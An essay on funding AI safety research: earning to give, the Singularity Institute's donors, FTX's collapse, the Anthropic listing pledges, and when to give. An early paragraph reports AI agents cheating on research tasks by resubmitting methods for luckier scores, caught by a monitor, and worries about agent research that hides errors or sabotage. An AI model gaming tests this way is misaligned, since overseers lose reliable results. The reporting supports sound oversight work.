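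Agents have done worse at research that has no clear score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the questions from two unpublished studies. The agents completed all the engineering, but the studies' original authors rejected both resulting papers. Two cases can't establish how often agents fail, and newer models may do better. Still, the results suggest that money can already buy the engineering in a research project, but not yet the judgement to decide what to try and whether the result means anything.

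A researcher with that judgement may become more valuable as a result. Suppose her work is worth $400,000 a year and she spends 60% of her time on engineering. If an agent does the engineering for $35,000, she has two and a half times as long for everything else. If the value of her work grows in proportion, it reaches $1 million. That strengthens the case for her to do direct work, and gives a donor a very good way to spend $35,000.

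In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues worry that agents will produce research that nobody can check properly. Even if the agents don't sabotage the work or fail to find a solution, the research could look convincing but contain serious mistakes that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then believe that a dangerous system was safe.

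Public tests reduce this danger for the faults that Chen and colleagues studied, but the agents still tried to cheat in 2.4% of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating involved resubmitting the same method in the hope of a luckier score, and an automated monitor caught it, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. On a question with no agreed test, a wrong answer could do more harm than no answer, so extra agent-hours could have negative value. A donor who buys research by the hour therefore also has to pay people to check it, and many of the people able to do that are the senior researchers safety organisations already struggle to hire.

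## What a community's combined earnings can pay for

Few people earn enough to pay for a research team and for reviewers to check its results, but a group of donors can share the cost. If 1,000 people earn $150,000 each and give away 10%, they raise $15 million a year. That pays for 75 researchers at $200,000 each, including overheads.

Whether 75 researchers is a lot depends on the year. The $15 million needed to fund them would have covered the Singularity Institute's budget nearly 28 times over in 2009, but in 2026 it is 1.5% of what Coefficient Giving expects to give to AI safety.

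### Three donors and a forum

In 2011, a LessWrong reader who was wondering whether to donate to the Singularity Institute analyzed its tax returns for 2002 to 2009. The analysis, *SIAI* (2011), shows how little money there was. The institute ended 2004 with about $32,000. In 2007, most of its donations came from three people: Peter Thiel gave $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and Brian Cartmell $75,000, a total of $323,000.

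The reader had expected to find lots of futurism enthusiasts giving small amounts, and admitted to having been "out to lunch".

People on ordinary salaries could have paid for all of this. Twenty-two people giving $15,000 each would have matched what the three big donors gave, and 37 would have covered the institute's entire 2009 budget. A few dozen software engineers could then have been the main funders of friendly AI research, but that has not been possible since.

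*SIAI Fundraising* (2011), an earlier draft of the analysis, warned that the institute would have to cut its services if it lost any major donor. The institute didn't have enough in reserve to run for a year. The draft suggested that LessWrong readers form task forces to apply for grants, compete for prizes, or write software and donate the proceeds. Persuading a few dozen more people to give a tenth of their pay would probably have been easier.

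The institute's matching campaigns brought in more of the forum's readers, but rich backers still supplied half the money. If the winter 2010–11 campaign reached its limit, readers would give a total of $125,000, as much as Thiel alone had given in 2007. Still, according to the analysis, 2010 was likely to be the institute's best year so far for both money raised and number of donors.

Relying on a few rich people also affected where the institute could work. One commenter on the draft thought the institute could save money by leaving the San Francisco Bay Area. Another replied that it would then lose its big donors and struggle to attract new ones, and cited the Wikimedia Foundation, which began to receive multimillion-dollar gifts a year or two after moving from Florida to San Francisco. An institute with hundreds of donors around the world could have moved somewhere cheaper at much less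 risk.

### Facebook shares, then FTX

Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna launched Good Ventures in 2011. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes this as part of a change in Silicon Valley, where earlier billionaires rarely turned to charity until long after their companies had gone public. (Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.) In 2015, Open Philanthropy added about $1 million of the couple's money to Elon Musk's research programme. In 2025, it gave about $409 million to AI safety, according to the November 2026 edition of the *AI safety funder bulletin*, an amount the thousand donors would take 27 years to give.

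For a few months in 2022, a second fortune, Sam Bankman-Fried's, seemed likely to match the first. Bankman-Fried, the best-known example of earning to give, had gone into finance in order to donate and then founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. In February his foundation opened the Future Fund, which planned to give at least $100 million that year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion, to projects that would improve humanity's long-term prospects. AI safety was one of its priorities. By September it had committed about $160 million.

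FTX went bankrupt that November, and the fund's staff resigned because they could no longer pay many of the grants they had promised. Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud. EA Crux Project's *Longtermist Funders* reports that other funders filled only part of the gap.

A collapse like this is especially hard on people who have just changed careers. Suppose a programmer left a $150,000 job in September 2022 because the Future Fund had promised her $100,000 for a year of safety research. She received half before November but never got the rest, and had to look for a new funder alongside everyone else who had lost a grant. FTX's creditors might also ask for the first half back, because American bankruptcy law lets them try to recover some payments made in the two years before a company fails. If she had stayed in her old job and donated $15,000 a year, she would not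 have lost any money in the collapse.

A thousand ordinary donors are much less likely to all stop giving at once. If 50 of them lose their jobs, their combined donations fall by 5%, which a research group can cope with. The protection is weaker if they all work in one industry, such as technology, because a slump there could put hundreds of them out of work in the same year.

FTX had also bought a stake in Anthropic for about $500 million. The bankruptcy estate sold it in 2024 for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors, so the gains since then have gone to the buyers.

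### Shares or salaries

Philanthropists will give AI safety nonprofits an estimated $1.6 billion in 2026, about $1.2 billion of it through Coefficient Giving. The total has recently grown by about 60% a year. The bulletin's November figures add up to about $1.85 billion for 2026, compared with about $570 million for 2025. Its new figures for the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($64 million) and Lightcone Commons ($45 million) are more than double the earlier ones, but its figure for Longview has fallen from $350 million to $200 million. The bulletin counts some gifts twice and includes $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which hasn't published its AI grants. Without that $250 million, its total is also about $1.6 billion.

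Very little of this money comes from salaries. Manifund and the Transformative AI Fund, the two listed funds most open to small donors, expect to give $12 million between them, or 0.6% of the total. The bulletin leaves out people's direct gifts to organisations, but more than 6,000 people would have to give $15,000 each for those gifts to add even 5% to the total.

The largest contribution from this community has therefore come from a few members' company shares. Thiel, Tallinn and Moskovitz all made their fortunes from shares in technology companies. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round for 2026, Tallinn paid for $34 million of the recommended grants and Moskovitz for $29 million. Together they gave over four times as much in that round as the thousand donors would give in a year.

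Earning to give can still be worthwhile, because founding a company is one way to do it, but the average gift is a poor guide to what the strategy achieves. Suppose 1,000 people set out to earn money for AI safety, and 999 of them give $15,000 a year while one becomes a billionaire and gives $100 million. The average gift is about $115,000, but nearly everyone gives far less. A person choosing between a software job and a safety job should estimate her giving at $15,000 a year, plus whatever she thinks her own small chance of great wealth adds.

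### What small donors can do

Small donors made the Singularity Institute a little less dependent on Thiel. They can also help an American nonprofit avoid the stricter tax rules for private foundations. To avoid those rules, a nonprofit funded by donations normally has to get at least a third of its support from the public, measured over five years. Any part of one person's giving above 2% of the nonprofit's total support doesn't count as public support.

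Suppose a new charity receives $1 million a year: $800,000 from one rich donor and $5,000 each from forty other people. Only $20,000 of the rich donor's money counts, so public support is $220,000, or 22%. The charity would then have to persuade the tax authorities that it deserves its status for other reasons. If forty more people gave $5,000 each, the figure would rise to 35% and the charity would pass, whereas another $200,000 from the rich donor would lower it.

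Some early donors also later advised large funders. Zvi Mowshowitz, who helped back the institute's match in 2011, is now an evaluator for Lightcone Commons. Perhaps he would have become one anyway, but people who spend years deciding where to give their own money get some practice for advising others.

Small donors can pay for projects that are often said to be too small to interest a foundation. The Long-Term Future Fund, which pooled donations from many people, did this for years before it closed in August 2026. Until 2024 it gave away $5 million to $6 million a year in 100 to 200 grants. Large funders now support small projects too, by paying other organisations to make the grants. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation with a $25.6 million grant from Coefficient Giving, has made 1,276 grants averaging about $7,200 each, nearly all of them in 2026.

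Donors between the two extremes may have more room to contribute. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press in a story carried by WFTV that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on any one funder. He also said he sees an outsize role for midsize donors. His organisation studies wild animal welfare, but an AI safety group that lost a promised grant in 2022 would presumably agree with him.

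### The Anthropic listing

Anthropic listed on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders have pledged $112 billion, an average of $16 billion each. The thousand donors would need over 1,000 years to give $16 billion.

Transformer reports that two of the co-founders, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, have also signed the Giving What We Can Pledge, a public promise to give at least 10% of one's income to effective charities. On a salary of $1 million, that would be at least $100,000 a year, far less than the shares are worth.

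The founders' pledge has stayed at 80% of their equity, so its dollar value has grown with Anthropic's valuation and would shrink just as quickly if the share price fell. In January, when the company was worth $350 billion, Fortune (2026) expected tens of billions of dollars to go to charity. In March, Transformer put the founders' pledges at $37.8 billion, based on a valuation of $380 billion.

Anthropic also matches its employees' gifts of shares. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which relays reporting by TechCrunch, says the company adds three shares for each one a longer-serving employee gives, and one for each one a newer employee gives. A $1 million gift of shares therefore becomes $4 million for charity if the donor is a longer-serving employee, and $2 million if the donor is newer. The company has reserved more than 550 million shares, about 3%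 of the total, for pledges made before the end of September.

TechCrunch estimates that Anthropic employees have pledged about $23 billion and that the match could add $53 billion. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that roughly half the staff take part in the matching. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, so the participants have pledged nearly $9 million each on average, before the match. The earliest employees probably account for most of the pledged money.

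The remaining $80 billion in TechCrunch's total belongs to Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which holds 5% of the company's shares. The fund probably won't pay for much independent safety research. It is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, and its first commitment is $200 million to study how AI affects workers. Anthropic says much of its own safety research will stay inside the company. It has also said it won't use the fund's shares for lobbying or political giving, which rules out some of the work that large funders already avoid.

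Nonprofits can't spend any of these totals this winter. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until the spring of 2027. Some will then put them in donor-advised funds, which have no deadline for passing the money on. The seven co-founders already have cash. Each sold about $280 million of shares in the listing, before fees and taxes, according to UNN's *Anthropic founders received nearly $2 billion during a record IPO*. Together they received $1.95 billion, more than philanthropists are likely to give AI safety in all of 2026.

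### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, owns an even larger block of shares, 26% of the company. It gained access to this wealth when OpenAI restructured in the autumn of 2025, as its chair explains (Taylor (2026), in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). Ransohoff (2026), in *The third wave of American philanthropy*, valued the stake at about $220 billion in May. Olson's October figure was only $130 billion, but it implies that OpenAI is worth $500 billion, which looks out of date because Fortune had already put the company at $750 billion in January.

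The foundation has so far given away a very small part of its stake. In March it pledged $1 billion in grants (Beaty, 2026, *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion*), less than half a percent of its $220 billion stake. By late September it had paid out nearly $200 million across all its programmes.

The foundation groups its plans for AI safety under "AI resilience", which Zaremba describes in *Resilience in the age of AI* as its next major programme, after life sciences and the effects of AI on jobs. In June the foundation was finalising more than $130 million of resilience grants. It hadn't published a list of them by 1 November, so outsiders can't tell how much will go to preventing catastrophes and how much to its other concerns, such as AI's effect on young people.

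### From a pledge to a research budget

A pledge of $112 billion can turn into a much smaller research budget. Suppose the co-founders honour half of it, a fifth of what they give goes to AI safety, and their foundations spend the money over ten years:

$112 billion × 50% × 20% ÷ 10 = $1.12 billion a year

That would pay for 5,600 researchers at $200,000 each and increase the field's 2026 budget by about 70%. It equals the total from 75,000 people each giving $15,000 a year. Halving any of the inputs before the division would halve the result.

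The 50% figure is a guess. Anthropic's filing calls the pledges "revocable voluntary expressions of charitable intent" and says they aren't legally binding. Hughes-Smith (2026), in *The Third Wave of American Philanthropy?*, wouldn't "bet the farm" on the expected sums, given the record of the Giving Pledge, in which billionaires promise to give away at least half their wealth. The historian Benjamin Soskis told the Associated Press that few technology executives have managed to give away everything they meant to. But he expects AI donors to move faster, because they believe AI brings both great danger and great promise.

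At least two figures can be compared with the 20%. One is a 2026 guess that the founders will spend 17% of all their equity on good AI safety work. Since $112 billion is 80% of their equity, the whole is $140 billion, and 17% of it is $23.8 billion, more than double the $11.2 billion in the illustration. The other figure comes from Coefficient Giving, whose donors have similar interests and which devoted up to 40% of its 2025 grants to AI safety. But the founders also have other plans, and at least one is about to donate to Trump Accounts, a government savings scheme for children.

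Ten years is fairly fast for a foundation. American private foundations have to pay out only about 5% of their assets a year, and spending at that rate would cut the first year's budget to $560 million. Ransohoff expects AI donors to spend faster. She estimates that about $370 billion of charitable assets could produce $37 billion to $100 billion a year for all causes, or 10% to 27% of the assets. Stan reports that Coefficient Giving's chief executive expects roughly $40 billion a year if both Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares.

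Chuzeville's *AI safety philanthropic capital* (2026) combines all the steps in one model, which he presents as a scenario, not a forecast. In his base case, AI safety has $0.41 billion available in 2027 and $6.84 billion in 2028. Anthropic's founders supply $3.68 billion of the 2028 money, and the OpenAI Foundation supplies the rest. He assumes the founders' charitable money totals $78.3 billion, so about 4.7% of it reaches AI safety each year. At the same rate, $112 billion would provide $5.3 billion.

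| Assumptions about the co-founders' pledge | AI safety money per year |
|---|---|
| Half honoured, a fifth to AI safety, spent over ten years | $1.1 billion |
| 17% of all their equity to AI safety, spent over ten years | $2.4 billion |
| Chuzeville's rate applied to $112 billion | $5.3 billion |

The three estimates differ by a factor of about five, which is fairly close for predictions of what seven people will do with their money. All three are large compared with the present budget.

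Chuzeville doubts that the field could use so much at once. In his model, it can spend only $0.92 billion responsibly in 2028 and can't use the full $6.84 billion until 2033. Around $20 billion would accumulate unspent in the meantime. However, philanthropists are giving about $1.6 billion in 2026, which is already more than his limit for 2028. He starts from only $220 million in 2025, while Coefficient Giving alone gave about $409 million by the bulletin's count. He counts a narrower kind of work, which may explain some of the gap.

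His growth rate, a 4.2-fold rise in spending between 2025 and 2028, may be more useful than his dollar figures. If the bulletin's $570 million for 2025 grew that much, the field could use about $2.4 billion in 2028. That would leave room for about $800 million a year more than it receives now, so even the smallest figure in the table would be slightly too much at first. Donors may well exceed this limit too, but giving money faster doesn't prove that the field is using it well.

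### Money from the technology that donors fear

Most of this wealth exists because its owners built advanced AI, so unlike a lawyer's donated fees, it may come from work that increased the risk. If their company raised the risk of catastrophe by two percentage points by intensifying the race between AI developers, and their donations eventually lowered it by one, the risk would still be one point higher than if neither the company nor the donations had existed.

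The usual reply is that Anthropic already exists. If a nonprofit refuses $1 million from one of Anthropic's founders, the company's work continues at the same speed and the nonprofit has $1 million less for research. Defenders of Anthropic add that other companies would have built similar systems anyway, perhaps less carefully. If they are right, the example's estimate of two points is too high.

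The first half of this reply is a good reason to accept the money. It doesn't help someone deciding whether to join an AI company in order to donate, because she hasn't done the work yet. She has to weigh any harm her work would do against the good her donations would do. The more the company is willing to pay her, the more she probably adds to its products.

Accepting the money can also make a nonprofit less independent. Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. But according to Transformer, Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on that policy, has noted that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the kinds of nonprofits that might do the reviewing. One critic compares this to a drug company paying the institute that evaluates its drugs. The researchers may be honest and the drugs may work, but if the drugs didn't work, the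 institute would find it harder to say so.

A related problem is that a group's funding can depend on Anthropic's share price. Suppose a review group gets most of its budget from people who hold Anthropic shares. It finds a serious fault in a new model, the company delays the release, and the shares fall by 30%. The group's donors now have much less to give, even if none of them resents the finding.

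Some funders have tried to avoid this. The Astralis Foundation, which plans to mobilise about $100 million in 2026, takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures say that by default they will keep no stake in the AI companies they invest in, and will donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. Moskovitz and Tuna, who invested early in Anthropic, have moved that stake into a nonprofit so that they don't profit from it personally.

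People with ordinary salaries can help here too. The thousand donors' $15 million is under 1% of what the field receives in 2026, but it could pay 75 people to examine AI companies' models. Those donors would have no reason to care how the findings affected Anthropic's share price, except for any shares their pension funds own.

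## Whether to give now or later

The thousand donors don't have to spend their $15 million this year. If they invested it at 7%, they would have almost $30 million ten years later. A researcher can't save a year of her time in the same way. If she spends it writing advertising software, she keeps only her savings and what she has learned. But if she spends it training for a harder job or recruiting other people, it can contribute to work done in later years.

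Donors can also borrow to give more now and less later. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, asks in *When should an effective altruist donate* whether a donor who sees very good opportunities today should do this.

### When work does the most good

Toby Ord considered the same question for labour in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). His main reason for waiting is that the further off a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help, which he calls nearsightedness. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer, then find that policy mattered more or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Donors who funded friendly AI theory around 2010 had a similar problem when AI advanced through deep learning instead.

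But some kinds of work do more good early. A movement heading in the wrong direction loses less if it changes course sooner. A person who learns a skill early has longer to use it. Ord thought an hour spent on building the movement could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to be done in stages, each finished before the next can start, though Ord was least sure how much this mattered.

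He guessed that specific research done in 2014 might have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later, while work on growth or direction might have ten times as much. He counted money among the things worth building up early, because donors can spend it on whatever turns out to matter.

All this assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away. Ord took those dates from a survey of 174 experts, whose median estimate for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. Twelve of those years have passed, and the student who in 2026 estimated the value of a safety career assumed a date of about 2033. If that's right, the period Ord set aside for specialist work has begun.

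In a later essay, *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that nobody knows when AI will arrive, and that people should plan together for a range of dates. Even people who expect it to arrive late can still have reason to act now. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* gives the example of building a community of AI safety researchers in China. This is more valuable if there is plenty of time, but it takes so long that somebody should start now.

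### The patient philanthropist

Philip Trammell, an economist at Oxford, argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that donors should consider waiting longer than a human lifetime before giving (*Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist'...*, Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020).

In his example, an investor can turn $1 into $1.06 in a year, while helping someone gets 4% more expensive because people are richer. The remaining 2% compensates investors, who are impatient, for waiting. A donor who doesn't care when the help arrives can earn that 2% every year. At those rates, her fund could do twice as much good after about 36 years and nearly seven times as much after a century. Later donors should also know more about what works, and they may see a better moment to act.

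Trammell mainly assumes that investors will stay impatient and that the fund will survive, keep its purpose and still have something useful to buy. Islamic charitable trusts called waqfs lasted for centuries and came to own a large share of some economies, but many eventually lost their property to expropriation. Trammell estimated about a one in three chance that within five years he would decide he should have recommended less saving.

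He also accepted that the argument changes if AI will transform the world soon, because a catastrophe would leave nobody to help and a utopia would leave little use for the money. He thought donors had an important but temporary opportunity to spend if transformative AI was likely within a decade, but he was less sure if it was further off.

*Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* gives a formula for how fast a fund should spend. The best share of its capital to spend each year is

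(rη − r + δ) / η

where r is the interest rate, η measures how quickly returns diminish, and δ is the discount rate, which here includes the chance each year that the fund is lost or stops being useful. In the logarithmic model η is 1, so the formula reduces to δ. The interest rate drops out because a larger fund makes each later dollar worth less by the same proportion. A fund with a 3% chance of being lost each year should spend 3% of its capital. If there is also a 10% chance each year that AI makes donations useless, it should spend about 13%.

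More detailed models of AI safety give different spending rates. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* recommends investing everything while human-level AI is very unlikely within the decade, then spending about 3% a year as the expected date approaches. In *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the same model's recommended rate never exceeds 5% a year, even if AI arrives early, though its author says the model isn't correct.

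In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) recommended that funders spend at least 5% of their capital a year, and in some cases as much as 35%. They thought the field was spending at most 3%. Their model leaves out labour, and it assumes a "fire alarm", a warning that powerful AI is close, after which funders can spend whatever they have left. Trammell found a fault in how they had modelled this, and Cook hadn't yet recalculated the results when he acknowledged it.

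A follow-up, *How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule on AI risk interventions?* (Cook, 2022), suggests that waiting too long is worse than spending too soon. A funder who was nearly certain that AI would come later, and then learns that it is coming soon, gains 40% by changing its spending plan, while a funder who makes the opposite mistake gains only 20% by correcting it.

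By these standards, the field is spending slowly. It will spend about $1.6 billion in 2026, less than 2% of the $100 billion or more that will be available in total, according to the LessWrong estimate. But much of that wealth is in shares the owners can't sell yet. Someone with $100,000 in the bank can't make those owners give sooner, so she has to decide what to do with her own money given what they will probably do with theirs.

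*Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity* (Trammell 2021) studies how donors who differ in patience respond to one another. In the simplest cases, impatient donors pay for everything early on and patient donors pay for everything later. Patient donors wait because others already fund the early years. In AI safety, the later years look well funded, so the same reasoning implies that a small donor should give now.

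### Before the Anthropic money arrives

Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting engineered pandemics, usually gives away half his income. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?*, Kaufman (2025) considered drawing on his savings to give more before Anthropic's employees became large donors.

He imagined a charity that will receive $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 could give it all now or give half each year. The second $100,000 would raise the charity's funding by 9% if given this year, but by only 1% if given next year. With logarithmic returns, it would do nearly nine times as much good this year as next.

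Kaufman knew that Anthropic might fail, that its listing might be a long way off, and that its employees might prefer other causes. In December 2025, participants in a forecasting market expected the listing around June 2027. It came seven months earlier, at five times the valuation Kaufman had mentioned.

A smaller increase still favours giving now. Suppose yearly funding for AI safety triples in two years, and the donor can earn 10% a year on her savings. Her dollar grows to $1.21, but in the logarithmic model each dollar then does a third as much good:

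$1.21 ÷ 3 ≈ $0.40

So waiting does about 40% as much good as giving today. Tripling is a plausible assumption, since the funder bulletin's totals more than tripled between 2025 and 2026.

The example assumes that a project she doesn't fund now is lost. Suppose instead that a new donor would pay for the same project in 2028. If she pays today, the project starts two years sooner, and the new donor can spend the dollar on something else. The new donor's dollar is worth 33 cents in today's terms, while hers would have been worth 40 if she had waited. Giving now is better if the two-year head start is worth more than 7 cents per dollar.

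A head start could easily be worth that much, because organisations take time to scale up their programmes, as Kaufman had found in his own work. If $100,000 today pays a research group to train two supervisors, the group may be able to make good use of $1 million in 2028 that would otherwise have gone to a weaker project. Kaufman also wished he had given more to 80,000 Hours before Open Philanthropy began to fund it.

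In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts* (2026), Kaufman reports that he and his wife drew on their savings to give away 81% of their 2025 income, about $143,000. He expects AI either to end in disaster, which would make their savings mostly useless, or to make the world so rich that they won't need them. The savings matter to him mainly if AI turns out not to be a big deal, which he thinks is becoming unlikely.

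His forecasts are more balanced than this suggests. He gives a 55% chance that the world will have changed substantially by 2028, and a 45% chance that it will still be fairly normal. He would have enough money if it stayed normal, because he estimates that his savings and the rent from his house could bring in about $100,000 a year. One reader with much smaller retirement savings found the post slightly worrying, which seems reasonable.

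### What would make waiting better

In the example, giving later beats giving now only if the donor's savings grow by more than 73% a year. Some AI shares have grown that fast. Anthropic's valuation more than quadrupled between January and November 2026.

However, much of the field's funding comes from the same shares, so they pay best when donors have plenty of money and worst when nonprofits are desperate for it. Suppose there is an 80% chance that funding rises to 3.6 times its present level in two years, and a 20% chance that it halves. On average it still roughly triples. AI shares double in the good case and lose 70% in the bad one, while an ordinary investment earns 10% a year in both. The table gives the good that one dollar does, compared with a dollar given today if funding stayed the same:

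| What the donor does | Funding rises | Funding halves | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives now | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Waits, with an ordinary investment | 0.34 | 2.42 | 0.75 |
| Waits, with AI shares | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.56 |

The AI shares earn more on average than the ordinary investment, but they do less good. The table also shows that a one in five chance of a collapse nearly doubles the value of waiting, from 0.40 to 0.75. FTX's bankruptcy in 2022 was such a collapse, and anyone with money set aside could have rescued projects that lost their grants. So it makes sense for some donors to hold a reserve, preferably not in AI companies.

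Better knowledge could also reverse the result. Waiting two years breaks even if donors learn enough in that time to find projects about two and a half times as good. Ord guessed a tenfold difference, but he was comparing work done decades apart. A donor is more likely to learn enough in two years if she is new to the field, or if a project she is considering will soon publish results.

The best use of money may also come just before powerful AI arrives, when donors could pay to run AI systems as safety researchers. The LessWrong estimate is that a dollar saved for this does a quarter as much good as a dollar given to nonprofits now, even after investment growth. Unusually good investing raises the figure only to about two-thirds, so a small donor should still give now. But nonprofits can use only a small part of the $100 billion, so the largest donors will have to save most of their money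 for something else.

The tripling also has to apply to the work she wants to fund. If Anthropic's donors pay for technical research but not for campaigns to pause AI, a dollar saved for such a campaign could still be worth $1.21 in two years. According to a forum post from February 2026, Anthropic matches its employees' gifts only if they go to 501(c)(3) charities, so lobbying groups may receive less of the new money. Small political gifts may also keep their value because the law caps each person's contribution, though campaigns need the money before an election.

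### Earning for five years and then switching

A software engineer might plan to donate $150,000 a year for five years and then move into AI safety. If funding triples in the first two years and then stays level, her five gifts will do as much good as about $390,000 given today.

As funding grows, her work becomes more valuable relative to money. Suppose a year of it is worth $300,000 in today's donations and costs the employer $200,000. The net value is $100,000, so she should donate. Once funding has tripled, the same work is worth $900,000 in donations made at that time. If the cost of employing her hasn't changed, the net value is $700,000, and she should take the job. This assumes that the new money doesn't attract many other people who could do the job just as well.

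Given those figures, she should switch after two years, not five. If she needs two years of training first, she should start now. Trammell similarly said of money in general that a skill may suddenly be in great demand when it is too late to use money to increase the number of people who have it.

When powerful AI arrives matters even more. If it arrives at the end of 2033, five more years in software would leave her about two years for direct work instead of seven. If it arrives at the end of 2045, she would have 14 years instead of 19, and may lose little by earning first. While still in software, she could study in the evenings or help a safety group part-time, so that she doesn't start direct work as a beginner.

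Kaufman once expected to move from earning to direct work around 2028. He left his technology job in 2022 instead, and thinks the change was well worth the fall in his donations. The February 2026 post also called this a great time to move into direct work, especially for people who could start organisations or pilot projects that could use much larger sums later.

That advice relies on money that most nonprofits haven't received. A reader of Kaufman's December post warned that effective altruists had relied too heavily on FTX's money, and that the failure of a young, unprofitable, fast-growing company is quite predictable. Anthropic has since listed its shares, but the promised donations could still shrink or arrive late. A donor who waits can still give next year, but an engineer who resigns may not get her old job back, so she shouldn't resign in reliance on a grant that hasn't been paid.

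Money can also distort people's choices before it arrives. Abraham Rowe (2026), in *Reflections on Anthropic and EA*, described being offered jobs that paid far more than he needed and had no clear benefit for the world. He was leaving his job to start a small charity, which he and others thought was the most useful thing he could do, but other effective altruists kept hinting that he was making a mistake.

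An engineer who plans to switch therefore has a good reason to keep some of her $100,000. If she keeps enough to live on for a year, she can start the new work before a grant arrives and look for another job if it never does.
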